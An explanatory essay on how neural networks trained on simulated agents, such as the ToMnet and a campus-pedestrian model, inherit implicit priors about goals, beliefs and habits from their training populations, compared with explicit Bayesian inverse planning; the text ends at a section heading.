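# How simulated training agents shape what goal-inference networks report

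## Inferring goals with networks trained on simulated agents

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Engineers want machines to do this so that a robot or software assistant can help someone who has not spelled out every wish. One way to build such a machine is to train a neural network on thousands of simulated agents. Researchers set these agents' goals, so they can check whether the network infers them correctly. They then test the network on agents that were not in its training data.

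Suppose someone leaves the office at noon, walks past a café on the corner and eats at another one ten minutes further on. They may prefer the far café. They may like both equally but wrongly think the near one is closed. Or they may go to the far one out of habit, having walked there every day since before the near one opened. The walk looks the same in each case, but a useful assistant would book a table for the first person and tell the second that the near café is open, while it is less obvious what it should do for the third.

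People disagree in much the same way. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 31 people a small map on which an agent ended up at a donut shop even though another donut shop was closer to its starting point. Some people wrote that the agent didn't know about the closer shop, some that it might prefer the one it chose, and others that it had set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way.

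Four terms help distinguish these explanations. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, such as a 90% chance that the near café is closed. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *planner* is the process that turns a reward function and beliefs into a policy, including the agent's biases and mistakes. The walker who prefers the far café has a different reward function from other people, the misinformed walker has different beliefs, and the walker with the habit has a different planner. The observer sees only actions. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call a model that predicts actions from beliefs and goals a forward model, and one that infers beliefs and goals from actions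 an inverse model.

### Explicit inverse planning

The older way to get an inverse model is to write down a forward model and turn it round with Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, did this for agents moving through simple mazes:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the prior, which is how likely each goal was before the agent moved. The factor before it is the likelihood, and to compute it one needs a planner. In the mazes every step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal (1 for a straight step, √2 for a diagonal one), so a perfect planner takes the shortest path. Real agents don't always manage that, and the usual allowance for their lapses is *Boltzmann rationality*:

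P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then continuing towards the goal, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The constant β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more often.

A hypothetical example shows how much the inferred goal depends on β. Walking to the far café instead of the near one reduces a walker's reward by 2 units. If β is 1, a walker who likes both cafés equally goes to the far one 12% of the time, and a walker who values the far one 4 units more goes there 88% of the time. An observer who thought these two walkers equally likely, and then saw the far café chosen, should be 88% confident of the preference. If β is 0.1, that confidence drops to 55%, because the choices are so erratic that either walker could easily have gone there.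 With β back at 1, the observer could add a third candidate, equally likely at the outset, who wrongly believes that the near café is closed and so always goes to the far one. The probabilities are then 50% for the false belief, 44% for the preference and 6% for a walker who likes both equally and chose the far café by mistake. The observer would give habit no probability, even after seeing the same choice a hundred times, because the model has no term for it.

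To handle false beliefs properly, the forward model has to include what the agent can see and how it updates its beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents such a model and tests it on a story about food trucks. A student passes a Korean truck, rounds a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the scene. The model produces the same inference. It multiplies a prior over beliefs and desires by the likelihoods of what the agent sees from where it stands, how it revises its beliefs and how it then acts. The action likelihood is Boltzmann-rational, with β fitted to the human participants' judgements.

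All of this explicitly assumes that the agent is roughly rational. The 2009 paper calls this assumption the "principle of rationality", and anyone who doubts it can find where it enters the model and replace it. The food-truck study deliberately made such a change in one comparison model, whose agent always knows the true state of the world. That model could not reproduce people's joint judgements about beliefs and desires.

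Evans and colleagues changed the planner to favor immediate reward, dividing the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. They then showed the model an agent that chose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. Given the same three choices, a model without this bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. Boltzmann rationality alone cannot represent this kind of bias. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) also infers goals with Boltzmann rationality, which it describes as a widely used choice that can account for non-systematic deviations from optimality.

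*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller example of explicit assumptions. The benchmark is a set of animated scenes that test whether a program's predictions about agents match infants' expectations. Each episode shows the program eight short trials of an agent's behaviour, and the program then judges whether a ninth is plausible. The paper's model has one prior over which objects an agent prefers and another over how efficiently it moves. The preference prior is flat (a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter at 1). The efficiency prior is an inverse gamma distribution over β, which expresses a weak expectation that agents are efficient rather than random, and in practice it covers five values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. After eight trials of clumsy movement the model predicts more clumsiness,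 and after eight trips to the blue object it predicts a ninth.

On the preference task, this model picked the more plausible of two endings 99.7% of the time, while the best of three neural networks did so 48.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the task with irrational agents, the model scored 96.6% against 73.8%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the final plausibility judgement on 220 synthetic episodes of their own, as the benchmark's training set contains no implausible behaviour. The main drawback, which they acknowledge, is that someone has to design all this structure by hand, which gets harder as environments and goals become more realistic.

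### Amortized inference

Explicit inverse planning is also slow. The program has to work out how an agent would plan for every candidate goal, and start again with each new observation. Amortized inference does most of this work in advance by training a network once on many simulated cases. The network then infers the goal in each new case in a single pass.

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the idea with a thrown ball. Someone measures how far the ball flew and wants to know the angle of the throw. First they choose a prior over angles, here a bell curve cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. They draw 1,000 angles from it and run a simulator, with wind and measurement error, to get a distance for each. Then they train a network q on the 1,000 pairs to minimise the average of

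−log q(angle | distance)

Training penalises the network when it gives low probability to the angle that produced the distance. For a throw of 13 metres, the trained network returns a distribution with two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there. It can also return distributions for throws of 15 or 16 metres without further simulation.

This method doesn't require anyone to write a likelihood, which is its main appeal when the simulator is too complicated for one. But people still choose the prior over angles and write the simulator, and the network approximates the Bayesian posterior for that prior and simulator. To apply the method to people instead of balls, we replace the angle with an agent's goals, beliefs and planner, and the distance with the agent's path.

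### The ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ToMnet, the best-known network trained on simulated agents to infer their goals. It is named after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The agents live in 11-by-11 gridworlds with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. An agent can move in four directions or stay put, and the episode ends when it consumes an object by walking onto it. The ToMnet receives the whole grid and every move as input, but not the agent's reward function, its policy or any label that identifies the agent.

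What makes the set-up unusual is the way Rabinowitz and colleagues arranged the training examples. Each one concerns a single agent and contains some past episodes of its behaviour, followed by a question about what that agent will do in a new maze. The next example may concern quite another agent. Memorising one agent therefore doesn't pay, and the network improves only by getting better at adapting to strangers from a little evidence. This is meta-training. The network has three parts:

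- The *character net* takes in the agent's past episodes, processes each one separately and adds up the results. Out comes the character embedding, a short list of numbers (two or eight in most of the experiments) that sums up how this agent differs from others.
- The *mental state net* takes in the character embedding and the current episode so far. Its output is a second embedding, for whatever the agent has in mind at the moment. The experiments with random agents and with agents that saw the whole maze did without this part.
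- The *prediction net* takes in both embeddings and the current state of the maze. It gives a probability for each possible next move and for each object that the agent will consume it before the episode ends. It also produces a map of the squares where the agent is likely to spend its time.

The loss has a term for each of these predictions, all with equal weight. For the next move it is −log of the probability that the network gave to the move the agent actually made, and the other terms work in a similar way. So the loss rewards accurate forecasts of visible behaviour. It contains no term for the agent's reward function, and the network could in principle do well without representing goals at all. In the terms used for such networks here, the ToMnet's outputs are behaviour heads, trained on what agents visibly do, whereas a goal head is trained on the goal labels that the simulator supplies.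 (A later experiment added a head for beliefs, which learned from beliefs that the simulated agents themselves reported.)

Even so, the network encoded information about goals. When Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted the character embedding to two numbers and plotted it, agents with different favourite objects fell into different regions. The embeddings also improved prediction. On unfamiliar agents trained by reinforcement learning, the loss for the next move was 1.12 for a network without the first two parts and 0.73 for the full network. Substituting another agent's character embedding raised the full network's loss to 1.69, so using the wrong embedding gave worse predictions than using none.

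One experiment resembles the two-café example. Most of the agents received a penalty of 0.01 for each step, but a fifth of them received a penalty of 0.5, so they generally went to the nearest object. The ToMnet learned to distinguish the two kinds of agent using a single past episode. If the episode showed an agent taking a long route to the orange object, the network predicted that the agent would go to the orange object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network was less confident and predicted that it would again take one close by.

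Rabinowitz and colleagues present the ToMnet as a break with explicit inverse planning. They write that earlier work relied on "hand-crafted models of agents as noisy-rational planners", while the ToMnet learns "from scratch" both its models of agents and how to do inference on them. In their closing discussion, they add that it does so "making few assumptions" about how the agents make decisions. This is a fair description of the network, whose layers contain no β and no planning formula. The same basic design was used for agents that moved at random, agents that planned and agents that had learned by trial and error.

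Rabinowitz and colleagues used a different kind of agent in the long-way-round experiment. They gave each one a reward function, typically with one strong favourite, let it see the entire maze, and computed its moves by value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best possible policy. These agents are the rational planners of the older models without the noise. None of them ever passes a near object because it thinks the object is gone or because it has always gone the other way, so a detour is good evidence of a preference, and the ToMnet was right to treat it as such. The ToMnet could not have learned from this training whether the same inference holds for an office worker at lunchtime.

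The ToMnet paper locates such expectations in the network's learned weights, which it describes as a "general theory of mind" that captures what the agents in the training set have in common. It treats these weights as corresponding to a prior, and the embedding formed while watching one agent as corresponding to the posterior. A reader can find the baby benchmark model's prior in a line or two of the appendix, but a ToMnet's prior is spread over all the weights of the network, so nobody can look up what it implies about habits.

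Researchers still build networks of this kind. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains one to recognise a partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, in the cooking game Overcooked. The possible intentions are listed in advance, and the game environment provides the labels. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) infer the beliefs, desires and destinations of simulated pedestrians. They are unusually open about their assumptions, which include that agents are approximately rational and take nearly the shortest path, and they call their network a "structured amortized inverse" of the process that generated the data. If a network of this kind is the inverse of a simulator, readers need to ask who chose its training agents to learn what assumptions about people are built into it.

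## Why a trained network inherits the statistics of its training population

In an ideal case, a few lines of algebra show how a network picks up assumptions from its training agents. The *simulated population* is the probability distribution from which the simulator draws agents and the worlds they act in. For each training example, the simulator draws a reward function R and a planner f, puts the agent in a maze and records its trajectory t. (Here t includes the maze and f includes the agent's beliefs.) The network's goal head takes in t and outputs a probability q(R | t) for each possible reward function. The loss for that example is −log q(R | t) for the true R, as in the thrown-ball example.

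### The derivation

Over the whole population, the average loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(R, f) p(t | R, f) log q(R | t)

where the sum runs over every combination of reward function, planner and trajectory. The planner influences which trajectories turn up, but q does not depend on it, so we can add up over planners first:

p(R, t) = Σ_f p(t | R, f) p(R, f)

Dividing this by p(t), the overall probability of the trajectory, gives p(R | t). Of all the times that t turns up in the population, this is the proportion in which the agent has reward function R. The loss then splits into two parts:

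L(q) = Σ_t p(t) [ H(p(R | t)) + KL(p(R | t) ‖ q(R | t)) ]

H is the entropy, or the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing t, and no network can reduce it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The network with the lowest possible loss is therefore

q*(R | t) = p(R | t) ∝ Σ_f p(t | R, f) p(R, f)

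This is Bayes' rule, as in explicit inverse planning, except that the network learns both the prior and the likelihood from the simulated population instead of having them written in by hand. The expectations about agents that a network acquires this way are its *implicit prior*.

In one version of the two-café example, half of the simulated walkers prefer the far café and half prefer the near one. A fifth of each group goes to the far café out of habit, and the rest go to the café they prefer. As a result, 60% of all walkers go to the far café, and 83% of those prefer it. A network that gives an 83% probability to that preference after a walk to the far café has an average loss of 0.65 bits on these walks. The loss would be 0.78 bits at 95% and 0.72 bits at 70%, so training pushes the output towards 83% from both sides.

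Because p(R, f) is a joint distribution, the best answer depends on which goals occur with which planners. Suppose now that only walkers who prefer the near café have the habit, and that 40% of them do. Half of the population still prefers each café and a fifth still has the habit, but after a walk to the far café, the probability that the walker prefers it falls to 71%. If only walkers who prefer the far café have the habit, the probability is 100%. A designer who published separate lists of the agents' goals and errors would publish the same lists in these two cases as in the earlier one. Drawing goals and planners separately assumes that they are independent, which excludes the possibility that people make more mistakes when they pursue things they care little about.

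The ToMnet has behaviour heads instead of a goal head, but the algebra is the same with the next action a in place of R:

q*(a | t) = Σ p(a | R, f, t) p(R, f | t)

The ideal forecast is an average of what every agent in the population would do next, weighted by how probable that agent is given the behaviour so far. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives this for sequences of any kind, whether the generators are loaded dice or, in principle, all computable programs. The paper notes that the loss depends on the sampled sequences and not on which generator produced them, so a network that minimises it averages over all the generators without ever receiving a label for one.

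*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of the same result and names two conditions that a real network has to meet. Some setting of its weights must produce the ideal answer (realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence).

Even then, the result covers only behaviour that occurs in the population. The loss weights every trajectory by p(t), so a trajectory that no simulated agent would produce adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network outputs for it. That output depends on how the network's layers generalise, as Ortega and colleagues note about inputs not seen in training.

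### The ToMnet's random agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the ToMnet on agents so simple that the ideal forecast has a formula. These agents wander around the usual 11-by-11 gridworlds without a reward function. Each chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities, wherever it is. The probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, a, controls how even the probabilities are. At a = 0.01, nearly every agent takes one action almost all the time. At a = 3, most agents mix all five. Rabinowitz and colleagues use "species" to mean the agents that share a value of a.

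For each species they drew 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet on 40,000 batches of 16 examples. An example contained between zero and ten past episodes, each cut down to a single move, and the network had to predict the agent's first move in a new maze. If an agent has made the same move in all of n past episodes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will make that move again as

(a + n) / (5a + n)

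| Past episodes, all with the same move | Species with a = 0.01 | Species with a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The trained ToMnets came close to the exact values. After one step to the left, the network trained on the first species assigned a probability close to 1 to another step left, while the network trained on the second species barely changed its prediction from the initial 20%. The two networks had the same architecture and loss, and differed only in the agents they were trained on.

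Rabinowitz and colleagues then tested each ToMnet on species other than its own. It made better predictions for the species it had trained on, and its errors on the others closely followed those of an exact Bayesian observer with the wrong prior. The formula gives a rough idea of how large these errors are. For the second move of an agent with a = 3, the average loss is 2.31 bits with the right prior and 5.05 bits with the prior for a = 0.01. Guessing blindly among five actions gives a loss of 2.32 bits, so an observer who wrongly expects orderly agents would do much better to ignore the evidence. Using the prior for a = 3 on an agent with a = 0.01 is a smaller mistake. It raises the average loss from 0.31 bits to 2.02 bits, which is still slightly better than guessing.

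Another ToMnet was trained on a mixture of the two species. Here the ideal observer has to infer both the agent's species and its individual tendencies. If the species are equally common, a first step to the left doesn't help identify the species, because agents of both species start that way a fifth of the time. The forecast for another step left is then the average of the forecasts for the two species, 0.96 and 0.25, or about 0.61. The probability that the agent belongs to the orderly species rises to 79% if it goes left again and drops to 5% if it does anything else. The ToMnet learned to make such inferences without species labels.

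The network's character embedding also matched the theory. The exact posterior depends only on how often the agent has taken each action, and in the two-dimensional embedding the agents spread out in different directions according to their most frequent action. Rabinowitz and colleagues write that there should be "nothing surprising" about this, given earlier results on meta-learning.

These agents have no goals, so the experiment tests predictions of behaviour, not reports of goals. But the ToMnet trained on reward-seeking planners learned what to expect of them in much the same way. Before observing a new agent, it predicted that the agent would move away from corners and, if it had access to only one object, would consume it. Both predictions are sensible for those planners, because every further step incurs a penalty until the episode ends. A ToMnet trained on the random agents would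 have no basis for either prediction, since those agents' moves don't depend on where they are.

### How close real networks come

The random agents are only one example, and an easy one. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on fourteen tasks. The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. In ten tasks they predicted the next observation, such as the next roll of a three-sided die with an unknown bias. In the other four they chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Their behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the exact solution on all fourteen tasks, and networks that started from different random weights converged on that solution during training.

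The similarity extended to the networks' internal states. Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into the running totals that a Bayesian observer would keep, and a third to translate back. The outputs remained close to the originals after translation. Ortega and colleagues had already seen something similar in a small network that predicted the tosses of a biased coin. Its memory states formed a lattice resembling one with a point for each combination of head and tail counts, although nobody had designed the network to keep count.

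An agent whose habits change is harder to predict. Genewein and colleagues studied this kind of problem with sequences of 0s and 1s whose bias changes at unannounced moments. They drew the moments of change from two different priors, each with its own exact prediction algorithm, and trained several kinds of network on each prior. In the best training runs, the networks predicted nearly as well as the exact algorithms, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error on one of the priors.

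They then tested the networks on sequences whose changes followed a third pattern. The networks trained on one of the priors performed about the same as the exact algorithm for that prior. Those trained on the other were slightly more robust than their exact algorithm, but the more closely a network had matched that algorithm, the less robust it seemed to be. Good training makes a network reproduce the statistics of its training population, which is a disadvantage when the sequences it encounters have different statistics.

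Whether a network can represent the ideal answer depends on its design. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) compares several designs on problems with known posteriors. Small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, were accurate to between 0.0001 and 0.001 bits. Simple feedforward networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, could accumulate evidence about something fixed but could not follow a state that changes at random. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Genewein and colleagues, whose LSTMs coped well with hidden changes, so the exact limits of each design are still unclear.

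Networks can also fail to tell species apart. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained transformers on functions that map each of 16 symbols to another. Half were rotations, which shift every symbol by the same number of places around a circle, and half were arbitrary one-to-one pairings. An exact observer who starts out 50% sure that a function is a rotation becomes 99.5% sure after three examples that fit one.

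A transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the ideal forecast when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15. Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random for each sequence and gave their order at the start. Each sequence still contained all the necessary information, but the network failed completely, and the probability it assigned to a rotation was off by 0.92 on average. Networks up to 112 times the size also failed, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason. The small network succeeded when the relabelling stayed the same throughout training. Under either labelling, it also succeeded on functions that undo themselves when applied twice, which it could recognise by matching symbols without arithmetic.

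A simulated population can therefore contain a distinction that the trained network never learns to make. Suppose that telling a habit from a preference requires comparing the lengths of two routes, and the network has not learned to do this. Its goal reports will then mix habits and preferences in a way that the formula for q* does not predict, however carefully the designer chose the proportions of each.

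### Priors broader than the training set

So far, "population" has meant the distribution that the designer specifies. But a network often trains on a limited number of agents drawn from that distribution, such as the 1,000 in each of the ToMnet's random species. The loss on those agents is lowest for a network whose prior covers only them. For the random agents, this prior and one covering the full distribution lead to similar forecasts, because there are so many agents and the network observes at most ten moves. In other cases the difference is large, and networks do not always end up with the narrower prior.

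*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) demonstrated this with linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. A transformer sees up to 16 inputs and predicts the noisy output for each from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and trained the transformer only on those.

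When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like a Bayesian observer who considers only those tasks, and it did poorly on new ones. Above a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks, it behaved like an observer with the whole Gaussian as a prior, and its predictions for new tasks were close to the best possible. Its training loss was then higher than a prior limited to the training tasks would have given. More training data per task made the network's prior narrower below the threshold and broader above it.

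The threshold also depended on the network and how it was trained. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, lowered it. Adding layers to a small network, or widening its internal representations, raised it. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training tasks can't fully explain what these networks do.

The broader prior still comes from the designer, however. Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Gaussian, and these networks learned that distribution. When the researchers instead drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the networks learned that one. By analogy, a network trained on enough reward-maximising planners might learn to handle any reward function the simulator could have drawn, but nothing in these results suggests that it would start to allow for habits.

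Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between the two priors as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. One of their tasks is nearly the same as predicting the ToMnet's random agents. Urns contain balls of several types, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 1, and a transformer sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next. It could do this by memorising every urn in the training set and working out which of them it has in front of it. Or it could generalise, by counting the balls so far and adding one to each count, which is the exact solution for an urn it has never seen. Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of these two predictors, with log odds of

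log [P(memorising) / P(generalising)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training urns. C is the penalty for its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants γ and α, and a third inside C, are fitted to the transformers' predictions. Early in training, C is larger than the first term, so the network generalises. The first term grows as training continues, and the network may switch to memorising. On the urns, the weights that the model gave to the predictors had a correlation of 0.99 with how close the transformers were to each one. The complexity penalty was smaller for wider networks, and these memorised more.

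Wurgaft and colleagues use this explanation to argue that the broad prior can be the Bayesian choice after all, once we count the bias towards simple solutions that the network brings to training. Their results also conflict with those of Raventós and colleagues, who found that above the threshold, longer training only brings the network closer to the broad prior. In the urn task, the networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when the number of urns was high.

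Both patterns appear in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains with ten states. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, so each chain resembles an agent whose next action depends only on its last. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them. With between 94 and about 7,000, it first learned to handle any chain, then switched to memorising with enough further training. Above 7,000, they expect the network to keep generalising indefinitely. They extrapolated this threshold from the time the switch took.

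The lower threshold arises because the parts of the network that memorise and the parts that generalise develop at the same time, and whichever predicts better early on suppresses the other. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the generalising part without changing the architecture, the lower threshold roughly doubled. It rose tenfold when they gave the network the identity of each sequence's chain, because this made memorising faster. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the retrieval part cut the upper threshold to about a tenth.

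These thresholds are for small transformers on artificial problems, and a network like the ToMnet would have different ones. There is some evidence that the ToMnet generalised from fairly few agents. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on agents trained by reinforcement learning, the full network's loss in predicting the next move was only 0.01 higher on 120 unfamiliar agents than on the 120 it had trained on. But the same procedure had trained both sets of agents, so the unfamiliar ones may not have been very different.

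The implicit prior depends on the architecture and the optimisation as well as the simulated population. A transformer trained on 1,000 Markov chains adapts to unfamiliar chains if training stops early, but treats every sequence as coming from one of the 1,000 if training continues long enough. Reading the simulator's code would not reveal which way a network behaves, so anyone who wanted to change its prior would first have to test it.

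## Choosing the goals, beliefs and worlds of the simulated agents

A simulator's code shows what a network had the chance to learn, though not what it will learn. Structured Machine Theory of Mind, the pedestrian network of Doering and colleagues, is a good example because the paper's appendices list nearly every setting. The network takes the walks of simulated people on a campus as input and estimates where each person's current walk will end, how often they go to each place, and which places they believe are closed.

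### How the simulator makes a walk

The campus has 24 destinations, four for each of six activities: attending class, getting food, studying, socialising, exercising and resting at home. Every simulated walk leads to one of them, and the goal head divides all its probability among the 24. It does this even when a person is out for some air or following a friend, and no destination is the correct label.

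Each agent has fixed preferences, which are the probabilities of choosing each category and each place within it. The researchers defined five characters, each with hand-set Dirichlet parameters: a studious science student, a social athlete, a sociable food lover, a homebody who studies and a well-rounded type. The 15 training agents come from these five. The science student's parameters include 5 for studying, 3 for attending class and 0.3 for socialising. Dividing each parameter by the sum of all six gives its expected share, so this type of agent should study on about 48% of its walks and socialise on 3%.

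These numbers reflect assumptions about which tastes go together. The two most studious characters socialise on an expected 3% and 2% of their walks, and the two most sociable ones study on 3% and 7%. All five would be very unlikely to produce someone who divides their time between the library and parties. This seems to have done little harm to destination prediction. When Doering and colleagues tested the network on 15 new agents with independently chosen parameters, it got 36.1% of destinations right halfway through the walk, compared with 36.3% for the agents it had trained on.

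Defining a preference as a frequency also removes the difference between wanting something and being used to it. In this simulator, a person who eats at the same café every day because they love it has the same preferences as a person who does so without thinking. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) describe their previous simulator in *HiVAE* and write that they drew preferences this way to reflect "habitual patterns".

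All 24 places are open, but an agent may wrongly believe that some are closed. It can have no other false beliefs. Below, a "closed place" is one that the agent wrongly believes is closed. Training uses eight sets of beliefs. One set has no closed places, and each of the others has three to five. Nine places are closed in two or three sets, six in one set, and nine, including all four homes, in none.

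Agents in this population are therefore either certain that a place is open or certain that it is closed. No place is actually locked, so no agent arrives at a locked door. Beliefs also stay fixed, so unlike the student in the food-truck story, no agent changes its mind after seeing something on the way. Nine of the places are never marked as closed in the belief labels, so training doesn't teach the network to report them as closed. One of the two test sets that Doering and colleagues held out has five closed places, two of which are among these nine.

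To choose a destination, the simulator draws a category, removes the closed places in it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a place. An agent that thinks its favourite gym is closed goes to another gym, and could go home instead only if all four gyms were closed, which never happens in the eight sets. Distance doesn't affect the choice, so in the two-café example a walk to the near café would be just as good evidence of a preference as a walk to the far one. Some of the ToMnet's agents, by contrast, were penalised so heavily for each step that they usually went to whatever was nearest.

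Each agent has one goal per walk, so it never stops for errands or gives up halfway. The simulator finds several of the shortest routes to the destination and picks one at random, with shorter routes more likely. In the *HiVAE* simulator, every agent took the single shortest route, which its designers called a key limitation. The new version adds some variety, but agents still never get lost, take a longer route for the scenery or avoid a street for personal reasons.

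Doering and colleagues write, "We also assume agents are approximately rational," adding that strongly irrational routes would break the link between intention and behaviour. This assumption covers only the route, and the agents' choice of destination is not rational in the usual sense. An agent that prefers one café to another by 60% to 40% goes to the second 40% of the time, whereas a reward maximiser would always pick the first.

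### Three losses and their labels

The network receives ten earlier walks by the same agent, five recent ones and the current walk so far, all as map coordinates. Training minimises

L = L_goal + L_desire + 5 L_belief

The goal loss is −log of the probability the network gave to the true destination. The desire loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's preferences over the 24 places and the predicted ones. For beliefs, the network outputs a separate probability for each place, and the loss is the average of −log of the probability the network gave to what the agent actually believes about that place. Closed places count five times as much as open ones in this average because they are rare.

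The simulator provides all three labels because it records the destination it drew, the agent's table of preferences and the agent's current set of beliefs. Someone following real pedestrians could record only their destinations. Doering and colleagues give this as their reason for using simulated people. They argue that without labels for beliefs and desires, nobody could tell whether a network infers mental states or only something that correlates with them.

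The choice of loss also affects the reports, even when the simulated population stays the same. The desire loss is lowest when the network outputs the average preferences of all agents that fit the evidence. This output cannot express that an agent is either the science student or the athlete. If a history fits both equally well, the output with the lowest loss describes someone who studies and exercises a fair amount, although neither character does both.

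The fivefold weight has a larger effect. Suppose that, given the evidence, a place is closed with probability p. The weighted loss is then lowest when the network outputs

q = 5p / (5p + 1 − p)

On average, 13.5% of places are closed in the training sets. A network that had learned only this average from the agents' walks would output 44% for every place. Anyone who read that number as a probability would think the agents were three times as ignorant as the designer made them. A user who knows the weight can undo the distortion by solving the formula for p, but the weight appears only in the training settings, not in the simulator.

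The last part of the design is a bottleneck. The goal head receives only the predicted preferences, the predicted beliefs and a summary of the current walk, not the earlier walks. A user can therefore change one of the predictions and see how the forecast changes.

### Comparison with explicit inverse planning

Doering and colleagues compared the network with an explicit model. Its prior over destinations comes from how often the agent went to each place in the ten earlier walks, with a small allowance for places it hadn't visited. Its likelihood for each step is Boltzmann-rational:

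P(next point v | current point u, goal g) ∝ exp(−β · distance from v to g)

They tuned β on validation data. The table gives the percentage of destinations each method got right for agents from the training group, on walks not used in training.

| Part of the walk seen | Network | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| 50% | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| 90% | 58.5 | 67.7 |
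| 100% | 55.6 | 93.1 |

The network is slightly more accurate than the explicit model in the middle of the walk. Doering and colleagues attribute this to the prior it learned from context, which matters most while the route is still ambiguous. But its 1.5-point lead at the halfway mark is about seven walks out of 480, and it doesn't hold for new agents, where the explicit model got 40.4% right and the network 36.1%. The new agents seem to have been easier to predict, since even a rule that only counts past visits did better on them, but the network did not benefit. This may be because its implicit prior suited the five characters, while the explicit model took its prior from each agent's own history.

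Late in the walk, the agent's choices outweigh almost any prior. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where one path leads one unit closer to the gym and one unit further from the library, and the other path does the opposite. If β is 1, an agent bound for the gym takes the first path 88% of the time, and an agent bound for the library takes it 12% of the time. Seeing the agent take it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the gym by 7.4, and three such choices multiply them by about 400. The model can infer the goal this way because it has the map and its formula closely matches how the simulator picks routes, a match that is not guaranteed for real pedestrians.

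The network has to learn both the map and the walkers' habits from coordinates in 2,040 training walks. Its result drops from 58.5% to 55.6% when it is given the final tenth of the walk, although a rule that named the place where the agent stopped would get every one of these walks right. Doering and colleagues point out that the network averages its internal representation over all the points of the walk and receives no signal that the walk has finished. In a walk of 50 points, the last point is the destination but contributes only a fiftieth of the average, which explains the drop.

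Pooling can't fully explain the shortfall, because the network is already nine points behind when it has seen 90% of the walk. Whatever the mix of causes, the network fell well short of the best possible answer for its own simulated population. Its errors at this stage come from the architecture and the amount of training, so changing the agents would not address their cause.

The effects of the extra labels and the bottleneck were less clear. At the halfway mark, a network that saw only the current walk got 28.0% right. Adding the earlier walks raised this to 31.5%. Adding the desire and belief losses did not change it without the bottleneck, but raised it to 36.3% with the bottleneck. When Doering and colleagues repeated this last comparison with five random starting points, however, the network without the bottleneck had the higher overall test score, 25.3% against 19.6%. They conclude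 that the bottleneck's main advantage is that users can edit what passes through it.

### Sparse and dense false beliefs

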